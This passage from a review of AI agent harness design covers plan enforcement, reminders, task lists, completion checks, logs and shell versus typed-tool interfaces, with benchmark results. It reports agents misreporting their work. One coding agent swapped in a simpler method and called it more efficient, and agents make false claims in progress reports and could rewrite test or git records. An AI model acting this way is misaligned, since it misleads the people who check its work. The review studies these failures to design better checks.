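unless the agent makes a new plan. This rule fixes the next tool but not its arguments. It can prevent the robot from checking its camera five times in a row, but a robot that calls the navigation tool at the right moment can still drive to the wrong room.

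The robot had to answer a question about safety rules, find a laboratory from a description of its work, and follow a person past a landmark that it later had to find again. Four models each attempted every task 20 times per condition in a simulator. The table shows each model's total successes under each condition, out of 60. A few of the published counts don't match the percentages beside them, so some totals could be off by one.

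| Model | No plan | Plan not stored | Stored plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 38 | 44 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 51 |

GPT-4o got nearly all of its improvement from writing a plan, and enforcing the plan added nothing. For GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest model, enforcement accounted for more than half of the total gain. On the landmark task, the hardest of the three, enforcing the stored plan raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 7 to 11 out of 20, GPT-OSS-120B's from 10 to 14, and Kimi-K2's from 13 to 14, while GPT-4o's stayed at 15.

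Mahmud and colleagues call these results indicative, because 20 attempts per task are too few to establish most of the differences for a single model. For the three open models combined, successes rose from 125 to 143 out of 180 attempts when the harness enforced the plan. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time.

The weakest model gained the most partly because it had the most failures left to fix. Enforcement recovered a net 37% of the remaining failures for GPT-OSS-20B, 31% for GPT-OSS-120B and 25% for Kimi-K2. As a share of remaining failures, the gains were therefore more even across the three open models than in raw counts.

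The researchers also compared the complete design with ordinary ROSA on a real robot, using GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated tool calls fell from 19.0% of all calls to 6.1%, and invalid or failed calls fell from 21.7% to 8.1%. The robot succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts, compared with 23 under ordinary ROSA, but that difference could be due to chance. In 10 of the 40 attempts with the complete design, the model still produced an incorrect plan, which enforcement can't correct.

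### Reminders and a feasibility check

A harness can also give an agent facts that the model can't reliably track. Yu and colleagues, from Huawei's openJiuwen team, built such a harness for an agent that uses desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and that can also run shell commands. The agent is limited to 100 mouse, keyboard and window actions, and the harness shows the model how many remain before each step.

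The harness reminds the model to save after six unsaved edits in one window and to act after it has looked at the screen eight times in a row. If a desktop action fails three times with the same arguments and the same reply, the harness suggests another approach. After six such failures, it blocks the call. A model that changes the arguments slightly can keep making the same mistake, because the harness counts only exact repeats.

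With Claude Opus 5, Yu and colleagues' agent scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so Yu and colleagues removed parts of theirs to see which ones affected the score.

On 93 tasks that involved several programs, the agent scored 83.19 with reminders, a repeated briefing and a rule against repeated failures. With all three switched off, it scored 77.08 when it could see only the latest screenshot and 78.08 when it could see all of them. The full version keeps the last three screenshots, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the reminders.

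The screenshots also seem to have mattered. Two attempts used up the action budget in the full version, compared with three without reminders but with every screenshot, and seven without reminders and with only one screenshot. An agent that can't see its previous window may waste actions finding its place again.

Before the first action, the harness also checks whether the task is possible. A separate run of the model inspects the relevant files and programs and reads notes on how those programs work. It can end the task as impossible only if it supplies findings and a reason. The harness checks that both are present but not whether they are correct, so the run can still end a feasible task by mistake.

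Removing this stage reduced the score from 50 to 47 on a set of 50 tasks, 14 of which were impossible. The agent still recognised all 14. It wrongly declared one feasible task impossible and failed two others because it missed conventions described in the notes. For example, it copied files from the home directory when "the current directory" meant the folder open in the terminal. On these tasks, the stage therefore helped more by supplying information than by judging feasibility.

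Even that benefit is uncertain. The full version had solved all 50 tasks, so the version without the check could only tie or do worse. Yu and colleagues ran each version once, and they note that the results of one or two tasks can change between reruns. They also tested only Claude Opus 5, so their results don't show whether a weaker model would gain more from reminders.

### Claude Code's task list

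When Claude Code launched, the model needed a task list to stay on track, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), which gives no pass rates. Claude wrote and updated the list with a tool called `TodoWrite`, which also displayed it to the user. The model still often forgot what it had to do, so the developers added a reminder every five turns.

As the models improved, these reminders became a problem because Claude tended to stick to the list when it should have changed its plan. Claude Opus 4.5 was also much better at handing work to subagents, and a simple list gave them no good way to coordinate. Anthropic replaced `TodoWrite` with a set of task tools. Tasks can depend on one another, several agents can share updates to them, and the model can change or delete them.

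On August 14, 2026, Anthropic stopped making the task tools available by default for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models. Its documentation now lists them as available by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list.

Users can switch the tools back on, and some have reason to because a list shows them how far the agent has got, whether or not it helps the model. Some applications use the list to display progress.

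Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*, measured one task with and without the task list. Without it, the agent took five turns instead of seven and wrote 40% less text, and the run cost $0.323 instead of $0.405, a saving of 20%. The agent also skipped ten calls that had only created or updated list items. One task isn't enough to establish a typical saving, and Ishikawa doesn't compare the quality of the results.

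Anthropic's Claude Code team also recently shortened its standing instructions by 80%, according to Willison's notes on a talk by the team. The team said lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' work worse.

### Checks before finishing

Agents often stop before the work is good enough. *AutoLab* (2026) ran four models in mini-SWE-agent on tasks such as making a program faster, and the models tended to submit too soon. A program can nearly always be made a little faster, so the agent has to decide when to stop. In response, *AutoLab* added instructions that encouraged persistence and discouraged early submission.

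*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a completion check in a coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The agent most often failed by writing a solution, rereading the code, deciding that it looked fine and stopping. The developers added a check to the harness that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and prompts it to verify its work against the original task. They also added instructions to write tests, run them and read the full output.

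With GPT-5.2-Codex, the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks out of 89. But the new harness also described the agent's folders and tools at the start, warned it about time limits, and suggested trying a new approach after many edits to the same file. Trivedy gives no score for the completion check alone.

The amount of reasoning also made a large difference. The agent scored 63.6% with the model at its second-highest reasoning setting throughout, but 53.9% at the highest, because many attempts ran out of time. The final version used the highest setting only for planning and checking. The developers chose their changes by studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

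LangChain's check is only a reminder, since the agent can reply that everything is fine without running a test. Claude Code's `/goal` command is stricter. The user states a condition, and after each turn a second, smaller model reads the conversation and checks whether the agent has met it. If not, Claude Code starts another turn and gives the agent the reason. The loop also ends if the second model judges the condition impossible.

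Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that the purpose is to stop the agent from deciding for itself what is "good enough". But the second model can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what appears in the conversation. A vague condition such as "the code works" lets the agent claim success without evidence. Anthropic advises users to name the proof they want, such as a test command that returns an exit code of zero. Users can also set up a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop. If the script runs the tests itself, it doesn't depend on the agent's account, although it can check only what its author thought to test.

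Anthropic reports no measurements of how much these checks help. *SHarP* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested several harnesses with parts removed, making one attempt per task. On 50 general-assistant questions, OpenHands scored 56% without its task tracker and 58% without the tool for declaring a task finished. Neither removal had a significant effect.

PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, had a very different result. It scored 80% on 50 questions without its completion tool, but only 42% when the researchers removed its reset tool or its standing instructions. Perhaps the agent kept looking for evidence when it had no way to declare itself finished. If so, that would support making it harder for some agents to stop, though a single run on 50 questions is weak evidence.

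### Whether checklists mainly help weaker models

Several results suggest that task lists and plans help weaker models more than stronger ones. In Fan and colleagues' ablation, a task list raised only the smallest model's pass rate. Enforcing a plan helped GPT-OSS-20B but not GPT-4o on the robot tasks. Anthropic dropped the list for newer models, which is consistent with this pattern, but it hasn't published the tests behind that decision.

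Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model in Szeider's study, used more tokens and solved fewer problems with a task list. Yet it is one of the models that still get a list by default in Claude Code. The list may still be useful there, because constraint problems are short and self-contained, while a coding session can involve many files and requests. Szeider didn't test the list with Sonnet, so we can't tell from the study whether a stronger model would have done better or worse with it.

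Whether a task list helps probably depends more on how a model fails than on its general strength. The list helped Fan and colleagues' smallest model because that model tended to stop too early. Haiku had much less to fix, since it succeeded in 111 of 120 attempts without a list. For a model that already finishes most of its tasks, updating a list is mainly extra work. But a strong model may need one for much longer work, just as a weak model can have little need for one on easy tasks.

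There is some evidence that plans and task lists help on long jobs. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on 45 game-building tasks, each with three rounds of work. The average score was 71.52 when the harness updated the plan between rounds and 63.39 when it didn't. Removing feedback from the previous round reduced the score to 65.23. This kind of plan is closer to a feature list kept across sessions than to a to-do list within one, and it can change in response to what the agent has built. In NanoHarness, an ordinary task list also gave two strong models small gains on the long job of rebuilding a program.

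The content of a reminder could also matter. A to-do list mostly repeats what the model has already written, which a strong model can remember or work out again. A count of remaining actions, a warning about unsaved work or a failed test gives the model new information. That may be why Claude Opus 5 did better with openJiuwen's reminders, if the screenshots don't explain the difference.

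## Logs and progress files

A task list can keep an agent on track within one session, but a job lasting hours or days may outgrow the context window and need several sessions, each starting with an empty history. In 2025 Anthropic published a harness in which every session reads a progress file and a list of unfinished features, adds one feature and updates both. Anthropic later stopped splitting the work into sessions because newer models no longer needed it, but kept the shared files. Automated research projects keep fuller logs, mainly so that others can check the results. There is little evidence that any of these logs help an agent finish more tasks. A controlled test of one kind of log found no benefit, and none of the other projects reports running the same agent without its log.

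### Memory for the agent, evidence for people

An agent can read a log to continue its work, and a person can read one to find out what the agent did. These uses call for different logs. The log an agent works from should be short, because it takes up part of the context window, and it can leave out whatever no longer matters. The log a person uses to check the work should be complete, especially about failures, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it afterwards.

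The harness can keep such a record automatically, since every tool call passes through it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, describes a hosted service that works this way. Its harness adds each event to an append-only log, whose existing entries can't be changed. The log is stored outside both the context window and the environment where the agent's code runs. If the harness crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. In an earlier design, everything shared one environment, and a failure there lost the whole session.

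An agent's notes can include things the harness can't observe, such as why the agent gave up on an approach or what it plans to try next. They can also omit or misstate events. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a coding agent that hit a time limit after 1% of the training steps. It replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one and called the change "vastly more efficient". A progress note written then could easily have presented the loss of the central idea as an improvement. Such notes need checking, given how often Yang, He and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in coding agents' work reports.

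Automatic logs have gaps too. If an agent with a shell runs a script that changes forty files, the log may contain only one entry with the script's name. Forty calls to a typed edit tool would leave forty entries, each recording the file and the changed text. A log of executed calls also misses any call that the harness fails to recognise.

### The same event in a log and in a note

Suppose an agent is building a chat application. It has just written the button that starts a new conversation, and it runs the tests. The harness could log the event like this:

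| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Action | `bash` |
| Arguments | `npm test -- new-chat` |
| Result | Exit code 1; four tests passed, one failed |
| Evidence | Full output in `run-0412.txt`, with a fingerprint of the file; code saved as version `7c1e9a2` |

The agent's own note might read "Built the New Chat button and ran its tests." This is true, but an agent reading it in the next session would have no reason to suspect a failure. A good note would name the failed test and suggest a cause, which the harness's entry can't do.

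The result is only a summary, so the evidence field lets a reader check it by opening the full output or rerunning the test on the saved version of the code. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The time matters because if the agent changed the button again at 14:20, a test that passed at 14:07 doesn't show whether the final version works.

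AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, recommends a similar log for handing work over. The log records what the agent tried, what bug appeared, the fix, whether it worked, and the project's current state. However, the speakers advise reading the full raw trajectory to find out why an agent went wrong. An agent's summary may identify the symptom but omit the observation that made a bad action look reasonable.

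### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, deals with agents that build a web application, such as a copy of Anthropic's own chat site, from a short request. Two failures recurred. The agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, a new session would see that much of the application worked and declare the job finished. Summarising the history as it grew didn't prevent either problem.

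Anthropic's harness uses the first session only for preparation. The agent writes a startup script, a progress file called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of every feature the application must have. It also saves a first version of the project in git, which keeps successive versions of the code. For the copy of the chat site, the list had more than 200 features. One entry is described as "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" and has five steps for testing it and a field called `passes`, which starts as false.

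Every later session follows the same routine, according to AI Engineer. The agent reads the progress record, starts the application and runs a quick test to check that the previous session didn't leave it broken. It then picks one feature that doesn't pass, builds it and tries it in a browser. If the feature works, the agent saves the code in git and sets `passes` to true. The harness keeps starting new sessions, each with an empty history, until every feature is finished.

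The feature list helps keep the agent from stopping too early, because an agent that finds 60 entries still marked false has a clear reason to continue. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to fill its context window partway through a feature. Git lets the agent return to a working version after a bad change. In its prompting guide for Claude 4 models, Anthropic advises developers to keep test results in a structured file and progress notes in ordinary text. Its sample notes include two fixes, the failing test to look at next and a warning against removing tests.

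The list depends on the agent's honesty and care, since the agent decides when to change `passes`. Anthropic chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file. The prompting guide also suggests telling the agent that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Neither measure prevents an agent with shell access from rewriting the file. A typed tool could be stricter by accepting only a feature's number and refusing to mark that feature as passing unless a test had succeeded since the last edit.

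According to VentureBeat, Anthropic described the harness as "one possible set of solutions" and had demonstrated it only on web applications. It also didn't know whether several specialised agents would do better than a single general one.

### What newer models no longer needed

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes the next versions, which use three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports faults. The agents communicate by writing files for one another.

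| Part | First harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second harness, Claude Opus 4.5 | Simplified harness, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | New session after each feature | One continuous session, with summaries of old steps | One continuous session, with summaries of old steps |
| Division of work | One feature at a time | Sprints of one feature each | One long build |
| Testing | The coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator tests after every sprint | Evaluator tests after the build |
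| Shared state | Feature list, progress file, git | Files and git | Files |

Anthropic had introduced the fresh sessions partly because Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarising the history didn't fix this, because the same session continued. Starting a new session did, but it took extra time and tokens and required a good handover. When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the resets had become "dead weight". The speakers at AI Engineer dated the change one model later, to Opus 4.6, but two written accounts from Anthropic give Opus 4.5, so that is more likely to be right.

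Anthropic next removed the sprints and let Opus 4.6 work through the whole specification in one go, because the model could build coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the generator started coding straight away and produced applications with fewer features. It also kept the evaluator, but moved it to the end. In a music program built this way, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Anthropic judged the evaluator unnecessary for simpler applications, which Opus 4.6 could build reliably alone.

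These decisions rest on a developer's inspection of a few finished applications, not on pass rates. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify the harness removed a lot at once and couldn't match the original's performance, so Anthropic switched to removing one part at a time. A game maker built with the sprints took about six hours and $200, while the music program took four hours and $124, but this isn't a fair comparison because the applications are different.

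*Unhobbling agent harnesses* (Martin, 2026) compares costs with and without two checks that Anthropic now considers redundant. On 44 simulated customer-support tickets, an instruction to look up each order again after a refund or escalation raised Claude Opus 5.5's cost from 1.59 to 1.95 cents per ticket, or 23%. In another test on the same benchmark, having a second model review every tool call raised the cost from 1.81 to 3.42 cents, or 89%. Neither check improved the results. The two baselines differ by 14%, so the 23% is rough unless the tests used different settings, but the 89% is too large to attribute to that variation.

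The shared files have outlasted these other parts for reasons less related to a model's weaknesses. Summaries of the history lose details and can drift from what happened, as AI Engineer notes, whereas a file keeps its contents until someone changes it. Files also let several agents work from the same information and let a person pick up the project days later. Even so, the speakers withheld the generator's record of its reasoning from the evaluator, because the evaluator could adopt the generator's misplaced confidence. The evaluator instead receives a structured handover and tests the application itself.

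For everyday coding sessions, Claude Code's instructions used to tell the model not to create planning or analysis documents unless the user asked for them, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The newest models no longer receive that rule. They also save notes for future sessions automatically, whereas users once had to request each one. As a result, more of an agent's long-term memory now consists of notes it chose to write.

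### Records of automated research

When an agent does scientific research, someone has to be able to check whether the results are real. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave OpenAI's Codex 12 hours to choose a question, carry out a study on a laptop and write a paper. The agent had to keep append-only records, including

- each plan, saved in git before the experiments that used it
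- a timeline of events, with every message the agent received from outside
- each claim in the paper, with its evidence and whether it was exploratory
- each request to another model, with the reply and the cost.

The agent also had to supply a single command that regenerates every number, table and figure in the paper without using AI. A reviewing agent, using a model from a different developer, ran this command on a copy of the files and checked that the plans came before the results. The research agent then had two hours to revise the paper.

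All five evaluation runs produced a paper whose results could be recalculated, but the reviewer found problems of interpretation in every first draft. The timeline helps support Fujimura's claim that no human gave research advice along the way. Fujimura also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that people or models checking automated research detect problems such as data leakage and selective reporting far better from logs and code than from the finished paper alone. This is evidence that logs help catch errors, but it doesn't show whether they make the agent more successful.

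These records are vulnerable because the agent keeps them itself. With a shell, it can rewrite a project's git history or give a saved version a false date. A copy that the harness sends elsewhere during the work would be harder to alter. Fujimura's instructions told the agent not to read the folders of earlier runs, but nothing blocked it from doing so.

Trehan and Chopra used logs mainly as memory for their agents. They made four attempts at machine-learning research with agents based on older models from Google and Anthropic, and three of the attempts failed. As the projects grew, the agents lost track of earlier decisions and repeated finished work. The coding agent made up training settings instead of looking up the planned ones. The researchers added a settings file that every prompt referred to, and had the agent write a log at the end of each session.

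The researchers judged that the logs helped, but the logs became hard to manage as they grew. The agent also didn't always read the files available to it. When writing the paper, it relied on recent results and skipped the earliest notes, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no explanation of their purpose.

Both projects are case reports, and neither includes a matched set of runs without logs, so only the researchers' impressions indicate whether logs helped the agents succeed. Fujimura changed the instructions over 13 development runs and calls the outcomes "observations, not controlled comparisons" because the model and other conditions also changed.

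### Retrieving stored results

Fan and colleagues tested one kind of log in their ablation with four models by comparing two versions of their harness. Both replaced bulky old tool results with short notes when the history grew too long. One version discarded the originals, while the other stored them and gave the agent a tool called `recall_event`, which returned the exact text of any stored result it requested.

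They compared the two versions in 32 settings, covering every combination of four models, two benchmarks and four context window sizes. The version with stored results had a higher pass rate in 15 settings and a lower one in 14, and the two tied in 3, which is almost exactly the split expected by chance. A small benefit is still possible, because a sign test on the 29 comparisons that weren't ties needs at least 21 wins to reach significance.

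The agents rarely used the tool, which probably explains most of this. It was available in 64 settings, including another 32 in which the harness also summarised old steps, and in 36 of the 64 no agent ever called it. If agents don't retrieve anything, the two versions are nearly identical and most of the differences between them are due to chance. An agent working on code can also easily reopen the file or rerun the command, which gives a more current result than the stored one. Retrieval might matter more for results that an agent can't easily reproduce, such as the output of a test that took hours.

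Anthropic's hosted service gives agents a similar way to look up old events, on the grounds that nobody can predict which details a later step will need. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that giving agents this option isn't enough, at least with the models they tested. Anthropic's harness can also fetch events without a request from the model, which might work better. But the improvement Anthropic measured after its redesign was in speed. The median wait for a session's first output fell by about 60%, largely because sessions no longer had to set up a computing environment before the model could respond.

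The test provides little evidence about progress files. The harness stored results word for word, and the same agent could retrieve them within the same session if it thought to ask. A progress file is a short account written by the agent, and the agent in the next session is instructed to read it before doing anything else. That agent has no memory of the earlier work, so a log can help it far more. Pass rates can't measure the value of records that people use to check an agent.

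### The effect of logging on success

To isolate the effect of a progress file, researchers would need to give the same agent the same long jobs with and without the file, several times each. Neither Anthropic nor the two research projects report such a comparison. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) reviewed 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications on coding harnesses, and concluded that almost the only thing anyone had properly measured was a comparison of eight complete harnesses on 25 tasks. Fan and colleagues published their ablation in the same month, so that conclusion is an exaggeration, but their ablation didn't cover progress files either.

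The game-building test in *Harness-of-Harness* comes closer. Updating the plan between rounds of work raised the score, but an updated plan gives the agent new directions as well as a reminder of what it has done, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

A good experiment would also leave the code and its git history in place for the agent without a progress file. Anthropic's guide describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as extremely good at working out the state of a project from the files it finds. If newer models are even better at this, a progress file may add little to what they can learn from the project, except the reasons behind earlier decisions and the approaches that failed.

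## Office work through a shell or a fixed tool catalogue

Much of the evidence on interfaces comes from coding, where models have had the most practice with a shell. In September 2026 Mak and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published a comparison of bash and typed tools on office work, such as reviewing contracts and screening job applications. Agents with only bash scored 5 to 25 points higher than agents with only typed tools, and they cost less. Adding typed tools to bash did not raise scores. Bash probably did better largely because of what the tool catalogues left out. In a separate study by the software company ServiceNow, an agent with a single, very general typed tool did as well as one with a shell.

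### Five interfaces and two benchmarks

| Interface | How the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Typed tools | Calls tools from a fixed catalogue |
| Typed tools and bash | Uses either |
| Bash alone | Runs shell commands |
| Bash with saved tools | Runs shell commands and keeps scripts in a folder that carries over between tasks |
| Restricted programs | Writes Python programs that can call the catalogue's tools but have no shell |

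Mak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with each interface. They kept the task descriptions, basic instructions and stopping rules the same, and added guidance only for saved tools and restricted programs.

TheAgentCompany, the first benchmark, simulates a software company with chat, file storage, code hosting and project tracking. GPT-5 plays 17 coworkers the agent can message. In one of the 174 tasks, the agent compares CVs in the file store with hiring requirements it must find in the chat. The benchmark has no typed tools for agents, so Mak and colleagues wrote a catalogue of 60 typed tools.

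APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In most of them the agent writes an answer based on shared files, and in others it creates or edits a document. APEX-Agents comes with its own tool catalogue, and the study used 20 tools from it.

Both benchmarks give partial credit. TheAgentCompany's score depends on the checkpoints an agent reaches, and APEX-Agents' score depends on the share of criteria that a language model judges the agent to have met.

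### Scores and costs

| Benchmark | Interface | Score, Opus 4.8 | Score, GPT-5.5 | Cost per task, Opus 4.8 | Cost per task, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | $1.20 | $0.66 |
| TheAgentCompany | Typed tools and bash | 67.2% | 66.3% | $0.55 | $0.60 |
| TheAgentCompany | Bash alone | 69.4% | 67.1% | $0.37 | $0.56 |
| TheAgentCompany | Bash with saved tools | 67.1% | 66.4% | $0.35 | $0.61 |
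| TheAgentCompany | Restricted programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | $0.64 | $0.54 |
| APEX-Agents | Typed tools | 41.1% | 39.8% | $0.73 | $0.52 |
| APEX-Agents | Typed tools and bash | 47.2% | 45.5% | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| APEX-Agents | Bash alone | 48.5% | 44.6% | $0.48 | $0.40 |
| APEX-Agents | Bash with saved tools | 46.9% | 45.9% | $0.50 | $0.44 |
| APEX-Agents | Restricted programs | 40.1% | 37.8% | $0.61 | $0.48 |

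Agents with only bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents with typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. With bash, the share of tasks that agents fully completed rose from about 25% to about 50% on TheAgentCompany and from about 24% to 29% on APEX-Agents.

The advantage on TheAgentCompany was consistent across tasks. Counting each task once for each model gives 348 comparisons, and bash alone scored higher in 161, lower in 15 and the same in 172. On APEX-Agents, bash alone scored higher in 220 of 960 comparisons and lower in 144.

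Scores averaged 0.6 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents when agents had typed tools as well as bash. The 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain of 2 points or more on either benchmark. The extra tools also raised costs by 5% to 49%. The increase was largest for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, where the text it processed per task rose from 264,000 tokens to 569,000. Agents made only slightly more calls, so much of the increase probably came from resending the definitions of 60 tools at every step.

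### Many operations in one call

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example of how typed tools can be inefficient. A manager asks which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget. The agent has one tool that lists the team, one that fetches a single person's expenses, and one that looks up the spending limit for a job level. It has to call the expenses tool 20 times. Each call returns 50 to 100 items, all of which enter the context window, and the model has to add them up itself.

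An agent with a shell can write a short loop that fetches each person's expenses, adds them up, compares the total with the limit and prints only the names of those over budget. This takes one call, and the model reads a few lines of output instead of more than a thousand expense items.

Mak and colleagues' agents did use bash this way. On TheAgentCompany, a typical bash call contained four commands. On APEX-Agents, it contained 12 lines of code, and about two thirds of calls included a loop or a condition. With typed tools, 16.2% of calls on TheAgentCompany exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% of bash calls.

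The median number of calls per task fell by less than in the travel example, from 13.0 to 7.5 on APEX-Agents and only from 14.0 to 12.8 on TheAgentCompany, where bash had its largest advantage in score. Combining operations therefore explains the lower costs better than it explains the higher scores.

### Programs restricted to the catalogue

Restricted programs let an agent combine operations without a shell. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this as programmatic tool calling. The harness presents each typed tool as a Python function, and the model writes a program that calls those functions. When the program calls a tool to fetch someone's expenses, for example, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the program. Only the program's printed output goes to the model. In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

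In Mak and colleagues' study, restricted programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than direct calls to the same tools. On average, they scored 3.5 points higher than direct calls on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though the second difference could be due to chance. They scored 21.2 points lower than bash alone on TheAgentCompany and 7.7 points lower on APEX-Agents.

A restricted program saves tokens by keeping intermediate results out of the history. But it can only call the tools in the catalogue, so it can't carry out a step that none of them supports, even by looping over them.

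The programs also failed more often than direct calls on TheAgentCompany, where 65.2% of programs ran successfully, compared with 93.3% of direct calls. This may be because one bad call or unexpected result can stop a whole program. The agents made limited use of the format, since a typical program contained only two tool calls.

How much trouble models have writing such programs depends partly on the model. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls for 14 models on 309 function-calling tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with programs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% both ways, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points with programs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 20 to 27 points, largely because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break.

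Programs also helped with very large batches of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when a task required more than about 70 at once, but a program made all 100 in the largest test. However, the functions in this benchmark only returned the arguments the model had supplied, so the models never had to handle a real result, such as a missing file or an unfamiliar spreadsheet. Handling such results is much of what makes office work difficult.

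### What the catalogues left out

The size of bash's advantage depends on the quality of the catalogue it is compared with, and Mak and colleagues wrote the one for TheAgentCompany. It covers functions that the tasks need from the four services, but not everything an agent can reach from a shell. Its six tools for local files can list, read and write them, but no tool in the catalogue runs a program, so an agent using only the catalogue can write code but can't test it. The gap between interfaces was largest in software engineering.

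APEX-Agents' own designers wrote its tool catalogue, and bash still did better than the catalogue there, though by a much smaller margin. The researchers' design choices therefore can't explain the whole result.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a catalogue's coverage more directly in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*. They work at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company IT. Their 729 tasks use ServiceNow's platform, the code-hosting service GitLab and the business system ERPNext. One agent had a publicly available tool catalogue for each platform, another controlled a web browser, and a third had a terminal and could send requests to each platform's API, the interface that other programs use to interact with it.

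The researchers then added a fourth agent with neither a shell nor a browser. Its only tool, `api_call`, took four arguments (the type of request, the address, the content and any search terms) and could send any request to the platform's API. They tested this agent with two models.

| Agent | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost per task, Sonnet 4.6 | Cost per task, Opus 4.6 |
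|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tool catalogue | 32.9% | 39.2% | $0.51 | $0.58 |
| Web browser | 72.2% | 79.9% | $3.29 | $3.97 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% | $0.56 | $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5% | 79.2% | $0.15 | $0.25 |

The general tool closed the gap with the terminal and cost far less. On these tasks, the shell evidently helped mainly by giving the agent access to the whole API. For 285 of the 729 tasks, the public catalogues lacked a required tool. On the remaining tasks, the terminal agent led the catalogue agent by 15 to 22 points, depending on the model, compared with 35 to 40 points across all tasks. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the catalogue tools accept too few arguments. A tool for reporting an IT incident, for example, might let the agent fill in only a handful of the dozens of fields that the API accepts.

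A larger catalogue was not necessarily better. The terminal agent led by 58 to 64 points on ServiceNow's platform, where the catalogue had 83 tools. It led by 7 to 12 points on ERPNext, whose seven tools could create, read or update any kind of record.

Bechard and colleagues don't suggest replacing the shell with one general tool. Their tasks usually needed only a few requests to a single system. A shell should be more useful when an agent has to change hundreds of records or filter a result too large for the context window. The researchers also used off-the-shelf catalogues and chose not to improve them, so the results don't show how well a carefully designed catalogue would do.

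None of these agents was very reliable on recurring work. The tasks on ServiceNow's platform came in 33 types with ten variants each, such as the same form filled in with different values. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded in about 79% of attempts but completed all ten variants for only 41% of task types. The catalogue agent didn't complete all ten for any type.

### Equal access in two forms

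If missing operations cause most of the gap, it should shrink when typed tools and commands can do the same things. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) generated typed tools and text commands from the same list of actions, then tested six models in a simulated household, an online shop and a set of science experiments. Commands scored higher in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and typed tools scored higher in the other eight.

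The format still made a large difference for some models. In the household, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% with commands and 20.1% with typed tools, but in the shop it scored 4.9 points higher with typed tools. Each command carried out a single action, so the experiment compares two ways of writing an action and doesn't test a shell's ability to combine several.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) used a real shell. Its agents carried out a six-part job on GitHub, including applying a patch and opening a pull request, with either 44 typed tools or GitHub's command-line program. In the main experiment, 3 of 19 attempts failed with each interface. In 13 matched pairs of successful attempts, typed tools used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The study can't establish which interface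 uses fewer input tokens, because it tested only one task and the range was so wide. But typed tools that covered the whole job showed no sign of the large deficit in Mak and colleagues' study.

### Tools the agent writes and keeps

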